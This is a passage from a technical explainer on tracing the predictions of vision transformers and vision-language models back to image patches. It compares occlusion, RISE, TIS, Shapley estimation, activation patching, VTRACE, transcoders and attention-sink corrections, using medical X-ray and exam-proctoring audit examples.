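Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. In the original DINOv2 models, the class token can act as a register because the residual connection carries its previous vector forward. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, this previous vector was much longer than the contribution from the patches. The class token was already close to its final state before the last layer, so a map of that layer's attention explains only the small corrections it made.

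Lappe and Giese also help to settle a disagreement about what these storage tokens hold. The smaller entries in a long token's vector can differ from image to image, although other researchers had concluded that long tokens are the same for every image because their vectors are almost identical. The longest register in the largest model has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, but a few enormous entries produce that figure, and layer normalisation shrinks them before the attention step. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a register as a constant just because its raw vector barely changes between images.

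### Tracing through every layer, or changing the model

One reply is that the problem comes from reading only the last layer. The information in a register came from patches earlier in the model. At the input, each patch token contains only its own pixels and position, so credit traced all the way back has a definite location. Suppose a register takes in information from the lung patches in layer 20, and the class token attends to that register in layer 40. A last-layer map can't assign the register's credit to any part of the image, but integrated gradients or AttnLRP can trace it back to the lung.

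This reply is sound but limited. Experiments by Wu and colleagues give it some support, since following credit through the layers improved TokenTM far more than counting lengths and directions did. But the reply holds better for some methods than for others. Rollout goes through every layer, but it counts attention to a sink as credit even if the sink's value vector is nearly zero. CDAM stops at the last block, so in a large model much of its credit may fall on registers. Anyone using CDAM should report how much credit landed on tokens without a location, since a map that accounts for 20% of the total credit deserves much less trust than one that accounts for 90%.

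Going through every layer also doesn't guarantee a stable trace. When Wróbel and colleagues rotated images by 5 degrees and shifted them by a few pixels, AttnLRP's maps highlighted different features. So did those of LeGrad, another method that combines gradients from many layers.

The other approach is to build models whose attention maps can be trusted. Lappe and Giese recommend omitting register tokens and adding the class token only in the final layer, so that the output has to come from the patches. Training would also have to stop patch tokens from storing information about the whole image, for instance by encouraging each token to resemble its neighbours. They didn't train such a model, and they leave open whether it would lose accuracy. The survey by Su and colleagues covers changes to attention itself, such as gates that let a head contribute nothing, which would remove one reason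 for attention sinks to form.

Neither change helps trace a prediction that a deployed model has already made, so buyers should ask for such a design before purchase. For a large model already in service, the auditor should refuse a last-layer attention map as evidence and ask for a method that traces predictions back to the input tokens.

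## Tracing by removing or replacing tokens

An auditor can measure a patch's effect on the model's score directly by removing or replacing the patch and running the model again. This requires no assumptions about how credit moves through the layers, but the size of the effect depends on what replaces the patch and which other patches remain visible.

### Covering patches one at a time or at random

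Occlusion covers one region at a time. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), where they slid a grey square across the image. If $x_{-i}$ is the image with patch $p_i$ covered, the patch's score is

$$A(p_i) = f_y(x) - f_y(x_{-i})$$

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives pneumonia a score of 0.90 on the full film and 0.35 with the marker covered. The marker's attribution score is then the difference, 0.55.

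The size of the covering square affects the result. A marker 20 pixels wide always extends over at least two 16-pixel patches, so covering one patch leaves part of the marker visible. If that part is enough for the model to make the same prediction, no single patch will appear to matter much. A square of 3 by 3 patches can hide the whole marker, but it also hides the shoulder next to it, so it's worth running both sizes.

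Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. Their method draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, often 7 by 7, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies it with the image. Hidden areas fade to a constant colour. After $K$ such masks, each showing any given point with probability $p$, the score of a patch is

$$A(p_i) \approx \frac{1}{K\,p}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_y(x \odot M_k)\,M_k(p_i)$$

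Here $M_k(p_i)$ is the mask's value at the patch, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible). About $Kp$ of the masks show the patch, so the formula gives roughly the average score over the runs in which the patch was visible.

The masks are random, so two runs of RISE give slightly different traces. With 4,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, each patch's average is taken over about 2,000 runs of the model. If the score varies between those runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.007, and a gap of 0.01 between two patches may be due to chance. An auditor should record the random seed so that others can reproduce the masks. The map is also coarser than the token grid, because each cell of a 7 by 7 mask grid is 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, the width of two patches.

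### What to put in the gap

Covering a patch with a grey square produces an image unlike anything the model was trained on. The model wasn't trained to treat grey as missing information, so the score may fall because the square was added rather than because the patch was removed.

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues point out in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* that the filler can also resemble another class by accident. Air looks black on a chest film, so a black square might raise the logit for "collapsed lung". Suppose the model has only two classes, with logits of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for collapsed lung. The softmax gives pneumonia a probability of 0.88. If the square raises the collapsed lung logit to 2, the probability of pneumonia falls to 0.50, although its own logit hasn't changed. Tracing the logit instead of the probability avoids this particular error.

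No filler is neutral; blurring, for example, keeps colours and rough shapes, so a blurred marker is still a bright spot. Englebert and colleagues used the same traces of ViT-Base to compare two fillers, covering patches from the highest-ranked down. As they did so, the probability of the correct class averaged 0.10 with the mean colour as filler and 0.39 with blur. For X-rays, a better filler is often the same corner copied from a film that has no marker, although the seam may leave an edge. If a patch's credit changes a lot between two reasonable fillers, the auditor should report both figures.

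Transformers can work without filler because attention accepts a sequence of any length, whereas a convolutional network needs a full grid of pixels. Englebert and colleagues' Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) therefore removes tokens after the model has added the position embeddings and before the first layer. Each remaining token still encodes its place in the image, and the removed ones can't affect the output.

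TIS doesn't choose the tokens at random. It first runs the full image and collects every token's activations from every layer, which for ViT-Base gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token. It groups these 9,216 patterns into 1,024 clusters, and for each cluster keeps the 98 tokens, out of 196, with the highest values. Tokens that the model represents similarly thus tend to stay in or drop out together. The model then runs on each set of 98, and a patch's score is the average over the sets that include it:

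$$A(p_i) = \frac{\sum_j w_j M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

where $w_j$ is the class probability for set $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the set includes patch $i$ and 0 otherwise. Take a film with three patches and sets of two. If lung and marker together score 0.9, marker and shoulder 0.8, and lung and shoulder 0.3, then the marker gets 0.85, the lung 0.60 and the shoulder 0.55.

On ViT-Base, the patches that TIS ranked highest raised and lowered the score more than those that RISE ranked highest. However, RISE's traces changed far less when the researchers altered the image slightly. TIS can also mislead when the auditor asks about a class to which the model assigns almost no probability. For a photograph of a kite (the bird) that the model labelled a bald eagle with probability 0.998, the "bald eagle" trace fell on the bird and the "kite" trace fell on the background. Removing the softmax moved traces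 for such classes back to the object, but made them less specific to the class.

Dropping tokens avoids unnatural inputs, as Englebert and colleagues argue, but only partly. The model doesn't have to process a grey square as if it were part of the scene. However, a standard ViT-Base trained at one resolution has always received 196 patch tokens, so it was never trained on 98, and since attention weights must sum to 1, every remaining token gets more weight than before. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so an auditor with only a query interface has to use filler instead. Englebert and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over directly to hierarchical designs such as the Swin transformer.

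### Two patches with the same evidence

Even with a perfect filler, the auditor must choose which other patches to leave in place when testing one. Suppose the hospital's films have a metal marker in one corner and the hospital's printed name in another, and the classifier can recognise the hospital from either. The pneumonia score is 0 with neither, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.95 with both.

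| Question | Calculation | Marker | Printed name | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall without this patch? (removal) | 0.95 − 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| How far does this patch raise the score on its own? (insertion) | 0.9 − 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| What does this patch add on average, over all orders? (Shapley value) | (0.9 + 0.05) / 2 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.95 |

An auditor who only uses removal would conclude that neither patch matters, even though the score depends only on them. Insertion identifies both patches, but the contributions it assigns them add up to nearly twice the actual score. The Shapley values, 0.475 for each patch, add up to the score, but no single change to the film changes the score by that amount.

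A RISE score means little until the auditor compares it with the scores of other patches in the same image, because even a patch with no effect can score well above zero. If RISE shows each patch half the time, the marker and the name each score (0.9 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. A patch of empty background, which has no effect, scores about 0.69, the average over all four combinations of showing or hiding the marker and the name.

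Removal and insertion give the opposite results when patches provide evidence only in combination. Suppose a phone spans two patches and the exam software gives a score of 0.9 for the whole phone and 0 for either half. Removing either half lowers the score by 0.9, inserting either half alone leaves it at 0, and each half's Shapley value is 0.45.

An audit report should therefore include the question with the number, because "the marker contributed 0.05" and "the marker contributed 0.9" are both true of the same film. Removal fits the student's question about the object in her hand, while insertion fits if the hospital wants to know whether a marker alone can trigger an alert. To find out whether the model relies on information about which hospital made the film, the auditor has to cover the marker and the name together, which lowers the score by 0.95. None of the single-patch methods includes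 that test, and the auditor will only think of it if she suspects that the two patches are interchangeable.

### Estimating Shapley values

For $N$ patches, with $v(S)$ the model's score when only the patches in set $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An ordinary vision transformer with 196 patches has $2^{196}$ possible sets of patches, about $10^{59}$, so nobody can compute this exactly. An auditor can instead draw random orders, reveal the patches one by one in each order, and average what each patch added. One order takes about 196 runs and gives one sample per patch, so 100 orders take nearly 20,000 runs for a single image.

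*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) moves most of this work into training. Its method, ViT Shapley, first fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with random sets of patches hidden. The copy hides a patch by zeroing all attention to it, so it needs no filler, and it learns to match the original model's predictions as closely as partial images allow. This fine-tuning answers the objection that the model was never trained to handle missing tokens.

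They then train another network, the explainer, which takes a complete image and outputs a score for every patch in one pass. There are no true Shapley values to train it on. Instead, the training uses the fact that Shapley values are the best additive approximation to $v$ under a particular weighting of the sets. The explainer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

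with the condition that all the scores together add up to $v$ of the full image minus $v$ of the empty one. The training draws sets of size $|S|$ with probability proportional to $1/\big(|S|(N-|S|)\big)$, which favours very small and very large sets. In the film with the marker and the printed name, the only sets between empty and full contain one patch. The fit would like to give each patch 0.9, but the scores have to add up to 0.95, and the closest equal split is 0.475, as before.

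This method traces the fine-tuned copy rather than the deployed model, so an auditor should check that the copy's logits on complete images are close to the recorded ones. The explainer's output is also an estimate, and may be poor for films unlike those in its training set. The auditor can test it by doing the 20,000 runs on a handful of films and comparing the results with the explainer's. Her records should include hashes of both the copy and the explainer, because retraining either one can change the trace even if the deployed model stays the same.

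### Patching activations instead of pixels

Izadi and colleagues argue that changing the input is a poor way to measure what a patch contributes. Removing a patch understates its contribution when other patches carry the same evidence, as with the marker and the printed name. Inserting a patch into a blank image creates an unnatural image that lacks the tokens that would have added context. For example, the model can't process a patch of fur on a white background as it would beside the rest of the dog.

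Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP) inserts a patch's internal vectors instead of its pixels. Activation patching, a technique from research on the inner workings of neural networks, replaces some of the values in one run of a model with values saved from another. CAAP runs the photograph and a plain white image through the model and saves the values from both. It then builds a mixed run for each patch. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the patch and its immediate neighbours (a block of 3 by 3 tokens) keep the photograph's vectors, while all other patch tokens keep the white image's vectors. The class token passes through every layer and attends to this mixture. In the remaining layers, the patched tokens update as usual. The final class score is the central patch's score.

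The fur token was computed alongside the rest of the dog, so it already includes that context. Izadi and colleagues can also compute all the scores at once, with the same results as separate runs, by giving each patch its own copy of the class token and preventing the copies from attending to one another.

They compared CAAP with ten other methods, including RISE, rollout and the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The figures below are insertion scores minus deletion scores. The difference is higher when revealing a trace's top-ranked pixels quickly raises the class score and covering them quickly lowers it.

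| Model | CAAP | Best of the other ten | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 (ViT-CX) | 16.3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 (Libra IxG+) | 23.3 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 (ViT-CX) | 18.5 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 (Libra IxG+) | 12.8 |

ViT-CX covers parts of the image with masks built from the model's patch vectors, and Libra IxG+ is a corrected form of input × gradient. CAAP led on three of the four models. It also led on photographs of pets and food, but RISE did best on ImageNet-Hard, which contains images that classifiers often get wrong. The comparison left out TIS and every Shapley method, so it doesn't show which perturbation method is best.

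Izadi and colleagues also compared CAAP with plain removal and plain insertion, which tests their argument more directly. On CLIP, the deletion score (lower is better) was 60.4 for traces from removal, 43.9 for insertion and 34.4 for CAAP. On DeiT3, the scores were 42.3, 33.3 and 31.6, so insertion came close to CAAP. The paper's combined scores for plain insertion are lower than the difference between its insertion and deletion scores, which makes CAAP's lead look larger than it was. On four convolutional networks, removal beat insertion, and CAAP's combined score was only 0.2 to 2.2 points above removal's. The case against input-level removal is thus strong for vision transformers but weak for convolutional networks. The paper's evidence is also a little awkward, because deletion and insertion scores themselves come from covering and revealing pixels.

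CAAP measures whether a patch's vectors are enough to support the class on their own. It would probably give high scores to both the marker and the printed name, which is what an auditor looking for spurious cues needs. The student couldn't use it to find out whether the software would still have flagged her without the object.

Like CDAM, CAAP will credit the lung patch if an early layer has copied the marker's content into the lung token. Stopping after two thirds of the layers limits this but doesn't rule it out for a particular film. The 3 by 3 block also spreads credit, because a marker that fills a single patch in the middle of the image falls inside the blocks of nine patches, all of which may get a high score. Patching single tokens would locate the marker more precisely, but it did worst of the four block shapes that Izadi and colleagues tried.

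Black, white, average colour, noise and blurred noise all gave similar test scores when used as the blank image. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed run has unusual internal values, since no real image produces nine tokens from a dog and the rest from a white page, but they report no harm to the results in practice.

### Classifiers that receive only selected patches

All these methods try to find out afterwards which patches mattered. A designer can instead build a model in which most patches can't matter. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, do this with iFAM, short for "inherently faithful attention maps". A selector processes the whole image, divides it into a few object parts and background, and marks each token as kept or dropped. A classifier then works only on the kept tokens. In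 every attention layer it adds

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } i \text{ or token } j \text{ is dropped} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

to the scores before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero.

Many earlier designs mask only the last layer's features, after the tokens have mixed, and their masks are often soft, with a small weight for every location. In iFAM, once the selector has fixed the mask, nothing in a dropped patch can change the classifier's output. An auditor can verify this by holding the mask fixed, filling the dropped patches with noise and checking that the logits stay the same.

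The guarantee doesn't extend to the selector, which processes the whole image and can pass on information through its choice of patches. If it learned to keep the left half of the image for cats and the right half for dogs, the classifier could get the answer from the positions of the tokens alone. Aniraj and colleagues reduce this risk by training the selector to find coherent parts that recur across images. Removing that training objective lowered accuracy on the hardest group of a cat and dog benchmark from 88.6% to 79.1%. The benchmark's dogs are mostly outdoors in the training images and indoors in the test images. An auditor should also change the background while leaving the mask free to move, since any shift in the logits must then come through the selector.

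The selector can also keep a spurious cue. When the model used eight parts on the cat and dog images, one consistently covered indoor furnishings. Aniraj and colleagues dropped that part for all images, without retraining, and accuracy on the hardest group rose from 78.8% to 81.7%. They found a similar problem in chest X-rays labelled for collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a drainage tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients. One part covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear but collapsed lungs seldom do. Dropping it raised the score on the hardest group from 65.9 to 67.3 but lowered the overall score from 92.1 to 90.6, on a scale where 50 is chance.

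iFAM loses little accuracy when backgrounds match the training data. On a dataset of 200 bird species, an ordinary fine-tuned model got 91.6% right and iFAM with eight parts got 90.4%. With the same birds on misleading backgrounds, the ordinary model fell to 68.4% and iFAM fell to 86.2%. The selector adds another pass through a network for every prediction. The mask is also a coarse trace, because it shows which patches could have affected the answer but doesn't rank them, and a kept patch may have had no effect.

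### Models whose score is a sum over patches

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, get a ranking by preventing patch tokens from mixing. In their Hindered Transformer (HiT), the attention step updates only the class token, and the MLP updates only the patch tokens:

$$z_{\text{next}}^{\text{class}} = z^{\text{class}} + \mathrm{Attn}(z^{\text{class}}, z^{\text{patches}}), \qquad z_{\text{next}}^{i} = z^{i} + \mathrm{MLP}(z^{i})$$

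Each patch token therefore depends only on its own pixels and position. The final class token is its starting value plus a weighted sum of patch vectors from every layer, and the classifier is linear, so the logit splits into one term per patch. Constants that belong to no patch are divided equally among the patches. SAP-ViT's logit also splits exactly, but over tokens that have already mixed with one another. In HiT, each term has a definite location, which no separate method has to estimate.

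But the terms depend on one another, because each includes an attention weight from a softmax over all the patches. For example, in a single layer, the lung might have a weight of 0.6 and contribute 5 at full weight, while the marker has a weight of 0.4 and would contribute 1. Their terms are then 3.0 and 0.4, and the logit is 3.4. Removing the marker raises the lung's weight to 1 and the logit to 5.0, even though the marker's term was positive. With more layers the effect can build up, because the class token's content in one layer determines where it attends in the next. HiT gives an exact share of the score, but an auditor who needs the effect of removing a patch still has to cover it and run the model again.

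HiT is also much less accurate than standard transformers of similar size. Its base version gets 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B and 83.6% for DeiT3-B. On the bird species, it gets 79.0%, while both DeiT models get 84.9%.

HiT's 75.0% depends partly on averaging blocks of 2 by 2 tokens as the model goes deeper. The trace then divides each block's credit equally among its tokens. If a marker fills one patch of a block and supplies all the block's evidence, the trace still assigns three quarters of the credit to the three neighbouring patches. A version without this pooling gives more precise traces but reaches only 71.5%. Replacing the averaging with small convolutions raised one small model from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolutions blend neighbouring tokens in ways that the sum can no longer separate.

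## Tracing the answers of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer in words. Exam software built on one might send it a webcam frame with the question "Is the student using a phone?" and get back: "She is holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand. Final answer: yes." A classifier produces one list of logits per image. This model produces a new list for every token it writes, where a token is now a word or part of a word. Each token $y_t$ depends on the image $I$, the question $q$ and everything already written:

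$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

An auditor therefore has to choose which words to trace. They can trace "yes" to examine the decision, or "rectangular" to examine the description behind it. Tracing "the" is usually pointless. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) found that pronouns, articles and prepositions came mostly from language patterns, while words for spatial or procedural relations depended strongly on the image.

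Saporita and colleagues block attention from one group of tokens to another across nine neighbouring layers and measure how far the answer's probability falls. If blocking lowers each token's probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%. To correct for length, they take the $L$-th root of the probability of an $L$-token answer, which brings the fall back to 5%.

The tests covered three models and used only questions that the models answered correctly. When the models wrote captions or answered questions about text in a photograph, the image directly influenced each word as it was written. When they answered chart questions step by step, the image contributed throughout the reasoning, but the final answer came mainly from the text the model had just written.

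### Replaying a written answer

Many services choose each token partly at random, so a second run can give different words. The auditor can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and comparing the logits at each position with the recorded logits. She needs the whole prompt, including the operator's hidden instructions, and every token the model wrote. If the service kept only the final sentence and discarded the reasoning before it, she can't replay that sentence properly, because the model used that reasoning to compute it.

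However, feeding back the recorded text can make a removal test misleading. Suppose the auditor covers the object in the student's hand but keeps the sentence describing it. That sentence is still in the model's input, so the probability of "yes" might fall only from 0.98 to 0.96. If the auditor instead lets the model write a fresh answer about the covered image, it might describe an empty hand and answer "no". The student wants to know whether the software would still have flagged her, and only the fresh answer can show that.

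### Two stages between the answer and the pixels

A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, first processes the image. Another module then converts the encoder's outputs into image tokens, which are vectors that the language model can use. LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL place the image tokens in one sequence with the text tokens. LLaMA 3.2-Vision keeps them separate and adds layers in which the text tokens attend to them. In both designs, the encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives the image tokens.

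A full trace therefore has two stages, from the answer to the image tokens and from the image tokens to the patches. If image token $j$ has credit $r_j$, and a share $E_{jk}$ of its content came from patch $k$, the patch's score is

$$A(p_k) = \sum_j r_j E_{jk}$$

Suppose a model writes "pneumonia", and the first stage gives 0.7 of the credit to the token at the lung and 0.3 to the token at the hospital's metal marker. Suppose also that 40% of the lung token's content came from the marker patch and 10% of the marker token's content from the lung patch. The marker's score is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55 and the lung's is 0.45, whereas the first stage alone would have ranked the lung higher.

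Gradient methods and relevance propagation can cover both stages in one backward pass if the software continues the pass into the encoder. Many tools stop at the language model's input and highlight the image square that corresponds to each image token. Locating that square requires tracking how the model processes the image, because many models change its resolution, cut it into tiles or merge neighbouring tokens, as *AnswerMap* (2026) points out. If a model merges blocks of 2 by 2 patches, each 14 pixels wide, one image token covers a square 28 pixels wide, whose position depends on the tile order.

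### VTRACE and the sum over all paths

*Tracing the Evidence* introduced VTRACE in September 2026 to follow credit from an answer through the model's written reasoning. VTRACE first builds one matrix of direct contributions between tokens. In layer $\ell$, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to token $j$, and each earlier token $i$ supplies part of it. VTRACE takes the vector that token $i$ passes on and subtracts the average for its kind (image or question text), leaving $\tilde f_i$, the part specific to that token. The direct contribution measures how far this part points in the same direction as the whole update:

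$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}\cdot\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\Big]_+}{\big\lVert\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention that token $j$ gives token $i$, $h$ runs over the heads, $L$ is the number of layers, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. After dividing $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$, VTRACE adds up all the paths from one token to another:

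$$R = \gamma\hat W + \gamma^2\hat W^2 + \gamma^3\hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma\hat W)^{-1} - I$$

In this equation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ (1 by default) sets the weight of longer paths. The sum is finite because a token can only influence later ones. Suppose the lung patch contributes 0.01 directly to "pneumonia" and 0.4 to the earlier word "opacity", which contributes 1 to "pneumonia". The patch's total credit is then 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.41.

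VTRACE scores each token by multiplying the credit flowing out of it towards the answer by one plus the credit flowing into it. Paths that merely pass through a token therefore raise its score too. The scores are useful for ranking tokens, but they don't divide the answer's probability into shares.

Finally, VTRACE measures how much the whole image and the whole question each matter. It replaces the image tokens, the question tokens, and then both with padding, and records how much the answer's log-probability drops each time. If the drops are 3, 5 and 10, the Shapley value of the image is (3 + 10 − 5)/2 = 4 and that of the question is 6. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that the ratio of the total image score to the total question score is 4 to 6. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the patches.

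The main tests compared VTRACE with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six sets of visual reasoning questions, from geometry problems to puzzles. Each method traced the same fixed response. The table shows scores averaged over the six sets, both for rankings of image tokens alone and for rankings of image and question tokens together. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

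| Method | Image: insertion | Image: deletion | Both: insertion | Both: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| FlashTrace | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

FlashTrace also follows credit through the written reasoning, but only for a limited number of steps. Compared with the best rival on each question set, VTRACE improved insertion by 6.8% and deletion by 9.3% for image tokens. For both kinds of token together, the improvements were 7.1% and 18.0%. VTRACE also led in most tests on Qwen3-VL-4B and two InternVL3.5 models, though rollout slightly beat it on image insertion for one set of puzzles with InternVL3.5-8B.

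Most of the gain came from summing over paths. With direct contributions alone, the image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer. Including paths of up to two steps raised this to 1.6%, paths of up to eight steps to 6.2%, and all paths to 8.5%. In one photograph of an officer, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit and 2nd after the full sum. An auditor who saw only the direct contributions might conclude that the model had based its answer on the question without using the image.

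The 8.5% depends on how VTRACE scales the matrix and weights long paths, so it doesn't measure how much the image mattered either. VTRACE includes a rescaling step because those raw totals are a poor guide. The matrix also leaves out the MLPs. It averages over layers, so some paths among the image and question tokens run from a late layer to an earlier one, which information can't do. The test scores suggest that the ranking is useful despite these limitations.

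VTRACE traces answers only as far as the image tokens, but its tests blur the pixels under the high-ranked tokens and run the encoder again. If those tokens' content had come mostly from elsewhere in the image, blurring those pixels would have had little effect. A token's position therefore seems a fair guide to where its content came from on average, though not necessarily in a single X-ray with a marker. The tests also kept the written response fixed, so they measured support for the recorded words, not whether the model would have answered differently. *Tracing the Evidence* adds that VTRACE can miss image regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect.

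### Tracing through transcoders

VTRACE shows which tokens passed information to which, but not what the layers computed from it. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tried to open up that computation in Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. For every layer they trained a transcoder, a stand-in that takes the MLP's input $x$ and approximates its output using a few active features:

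$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each transcoder has 40,960 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. The transcoders left about 5% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. The more common sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input, so it describes a layer's activations rather than the layer's computation.

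To trace a word, the researchers multiply each feature's activation by the effect of its output direction on the word's logit, then add up the products for each image token. In their example captions, removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten selected using sparse autoencoders. The highlighted patches also matched the words better. They report only selected examples, not averages over a test set.

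A control experiment paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top patches then changed almost nothing, but this is fairly weak evidence for the method, because removing *any* patches should have little effect on an arithmetic answer. The transcoders also found very few connections between the image and the answer. This is more informative, because a method that always produced a convincing path from picture to word would be useless to an auditor.

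The researchers then tested whether the shape of these paths could reveal a hallucination, an answer the image doesn't support. They used 150 responses, of which GPT-5 had labeled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They described each response's paths with five numbers, including their length and how far back in the text they reached. The paths behind hallucinations reached back 64 tokens on average, compared with 70 for correct responses, and used slightly fewer features.

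A simple classifier using the five numbers scored an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a hallucinated response as more suspicious than a correct one 68% of the time. Random guessing should score 0.50 but got 0.55 on this sample, which gives some idea of the noise. A signal this weak might help choose which answers to audit first, but it can't establish whether any particular answer is hallucinated. Damianos and colleagues claim only a "measurable, though modest" signal, and they warn against certifying a model as safe based on such traces alone.

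An auditor should also be wary of simple labels for the features, because only 4 of the 40,960 features responded to a single word, and about half responded to between 21 and 100 different words. The study locates image tokens only by their grid position, so its paths end at the encoder's output and skip the second stage.

### Attention borrowed from the text

Many tools for vision-language models still show attention maps. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) explains why the brightest spot on these maps is often misleading. The attention sink of a language model, called the text sink, is usually the first token of the prompt. In some models, a few image tokens also act as sinks, which the study calls visual sinks.

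The researchers examined ten models from four families, using large photographs with a known box around the object in question. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. In seven models, sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. They took 2% in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model. So the language model largely determines whether these sinks appear, whereas the storage tokens that led to the introduction of register tokens form inside the vision encoder.

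What the visual sinks have in common is that their keys point the same way as the text sink's key. When the researchers copied the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens, those eight drew at least 91% of the attention on the image. To remove a sink, they shift its key along the text sink's direction $\hat u$ until it matches the median image token, and leave the token's content alone:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j\cdot\hat u - \mathrm{median}_{i}(k_i\cdot\hat u)\big)\,\hat u$$

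The table gives results for the four models that have visual sinks and let every layer attend to the whole prompt. Each pair of figures shows the result before and after the edit.

| Model | Attention on the text sink | Brightest image token lies on the object | Correct answers | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
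| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

The freed attention went back to the text sink, and attention on the object stayed about the same. The object became the brightest spot only because no brighter spots remained. The answers hardly changed because the sinks' value vectors are tiny. In these models, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention step's output.

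A raw map from these layers can therefore badly mislead anyone who reads it. If the brightest spot in the exam frame is a patch of wall behind the student, her lawyer might argue that the software flagged her because of the wall, even though that patch may have contributed almost nothing to the decision.

Deleting the brightest spots from the picture afterwards isn't a safe repair. In the models built on Qwen3 that have sinks, it recovered less than half of the improvement from the key edit. In the three models without strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the very bright tokens lay on the object, so deleting them would erase the evidence.

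The key edit has exceptions too. Many layers of Gemma-4 attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the text sink. In those layers a few image tokens act as sinks instead, but they have values of ordinary size and affect the output, so removing them changed up to 22% of the answers. On Qwen3-VL-2B the edit lowered accuracy by seven points because it altered tokens that weren't sinks. An auditor should apply the edit only in a separate run that produces the map, and check that the answers stay the same.

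How well an attention map locates the object also depends on the layer. Zhang and colleagues found that in the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, around the middle of the network, the brightest token lay on the object in 80% of images even without the edit. *VIGOR* (2026) found that attention matched the relevant evidence best in the middle-to-late layers and much less well near the end. But an auditor who picks the layer whose map looks most sensible is selecting for maps that highlight the object, and could hide the reliance on a marker that she was meant to find. In one experiment, moving attention from the sinks to the rest of the image raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times without improving accuracy, so a clean map doesn't measure how much the answer depended on each region.

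### The model's own account of where it looked

A vision-language model can also explain its answer in words, which a student or a patient can follow much more easily than a heat map. Reasoning written before the answer can be a real cause of it, because the model computes the answer from an input that includes that reasoning, but an explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer. Even reasoning that does cause the answer may misstate what the model relied on in the image. For example, a model may write "opacity in the left lung" because of the metal marker and then conclude "pneumonia" from its own sentence. To check this, the auditor has to trace the word "opacity" back to the image.

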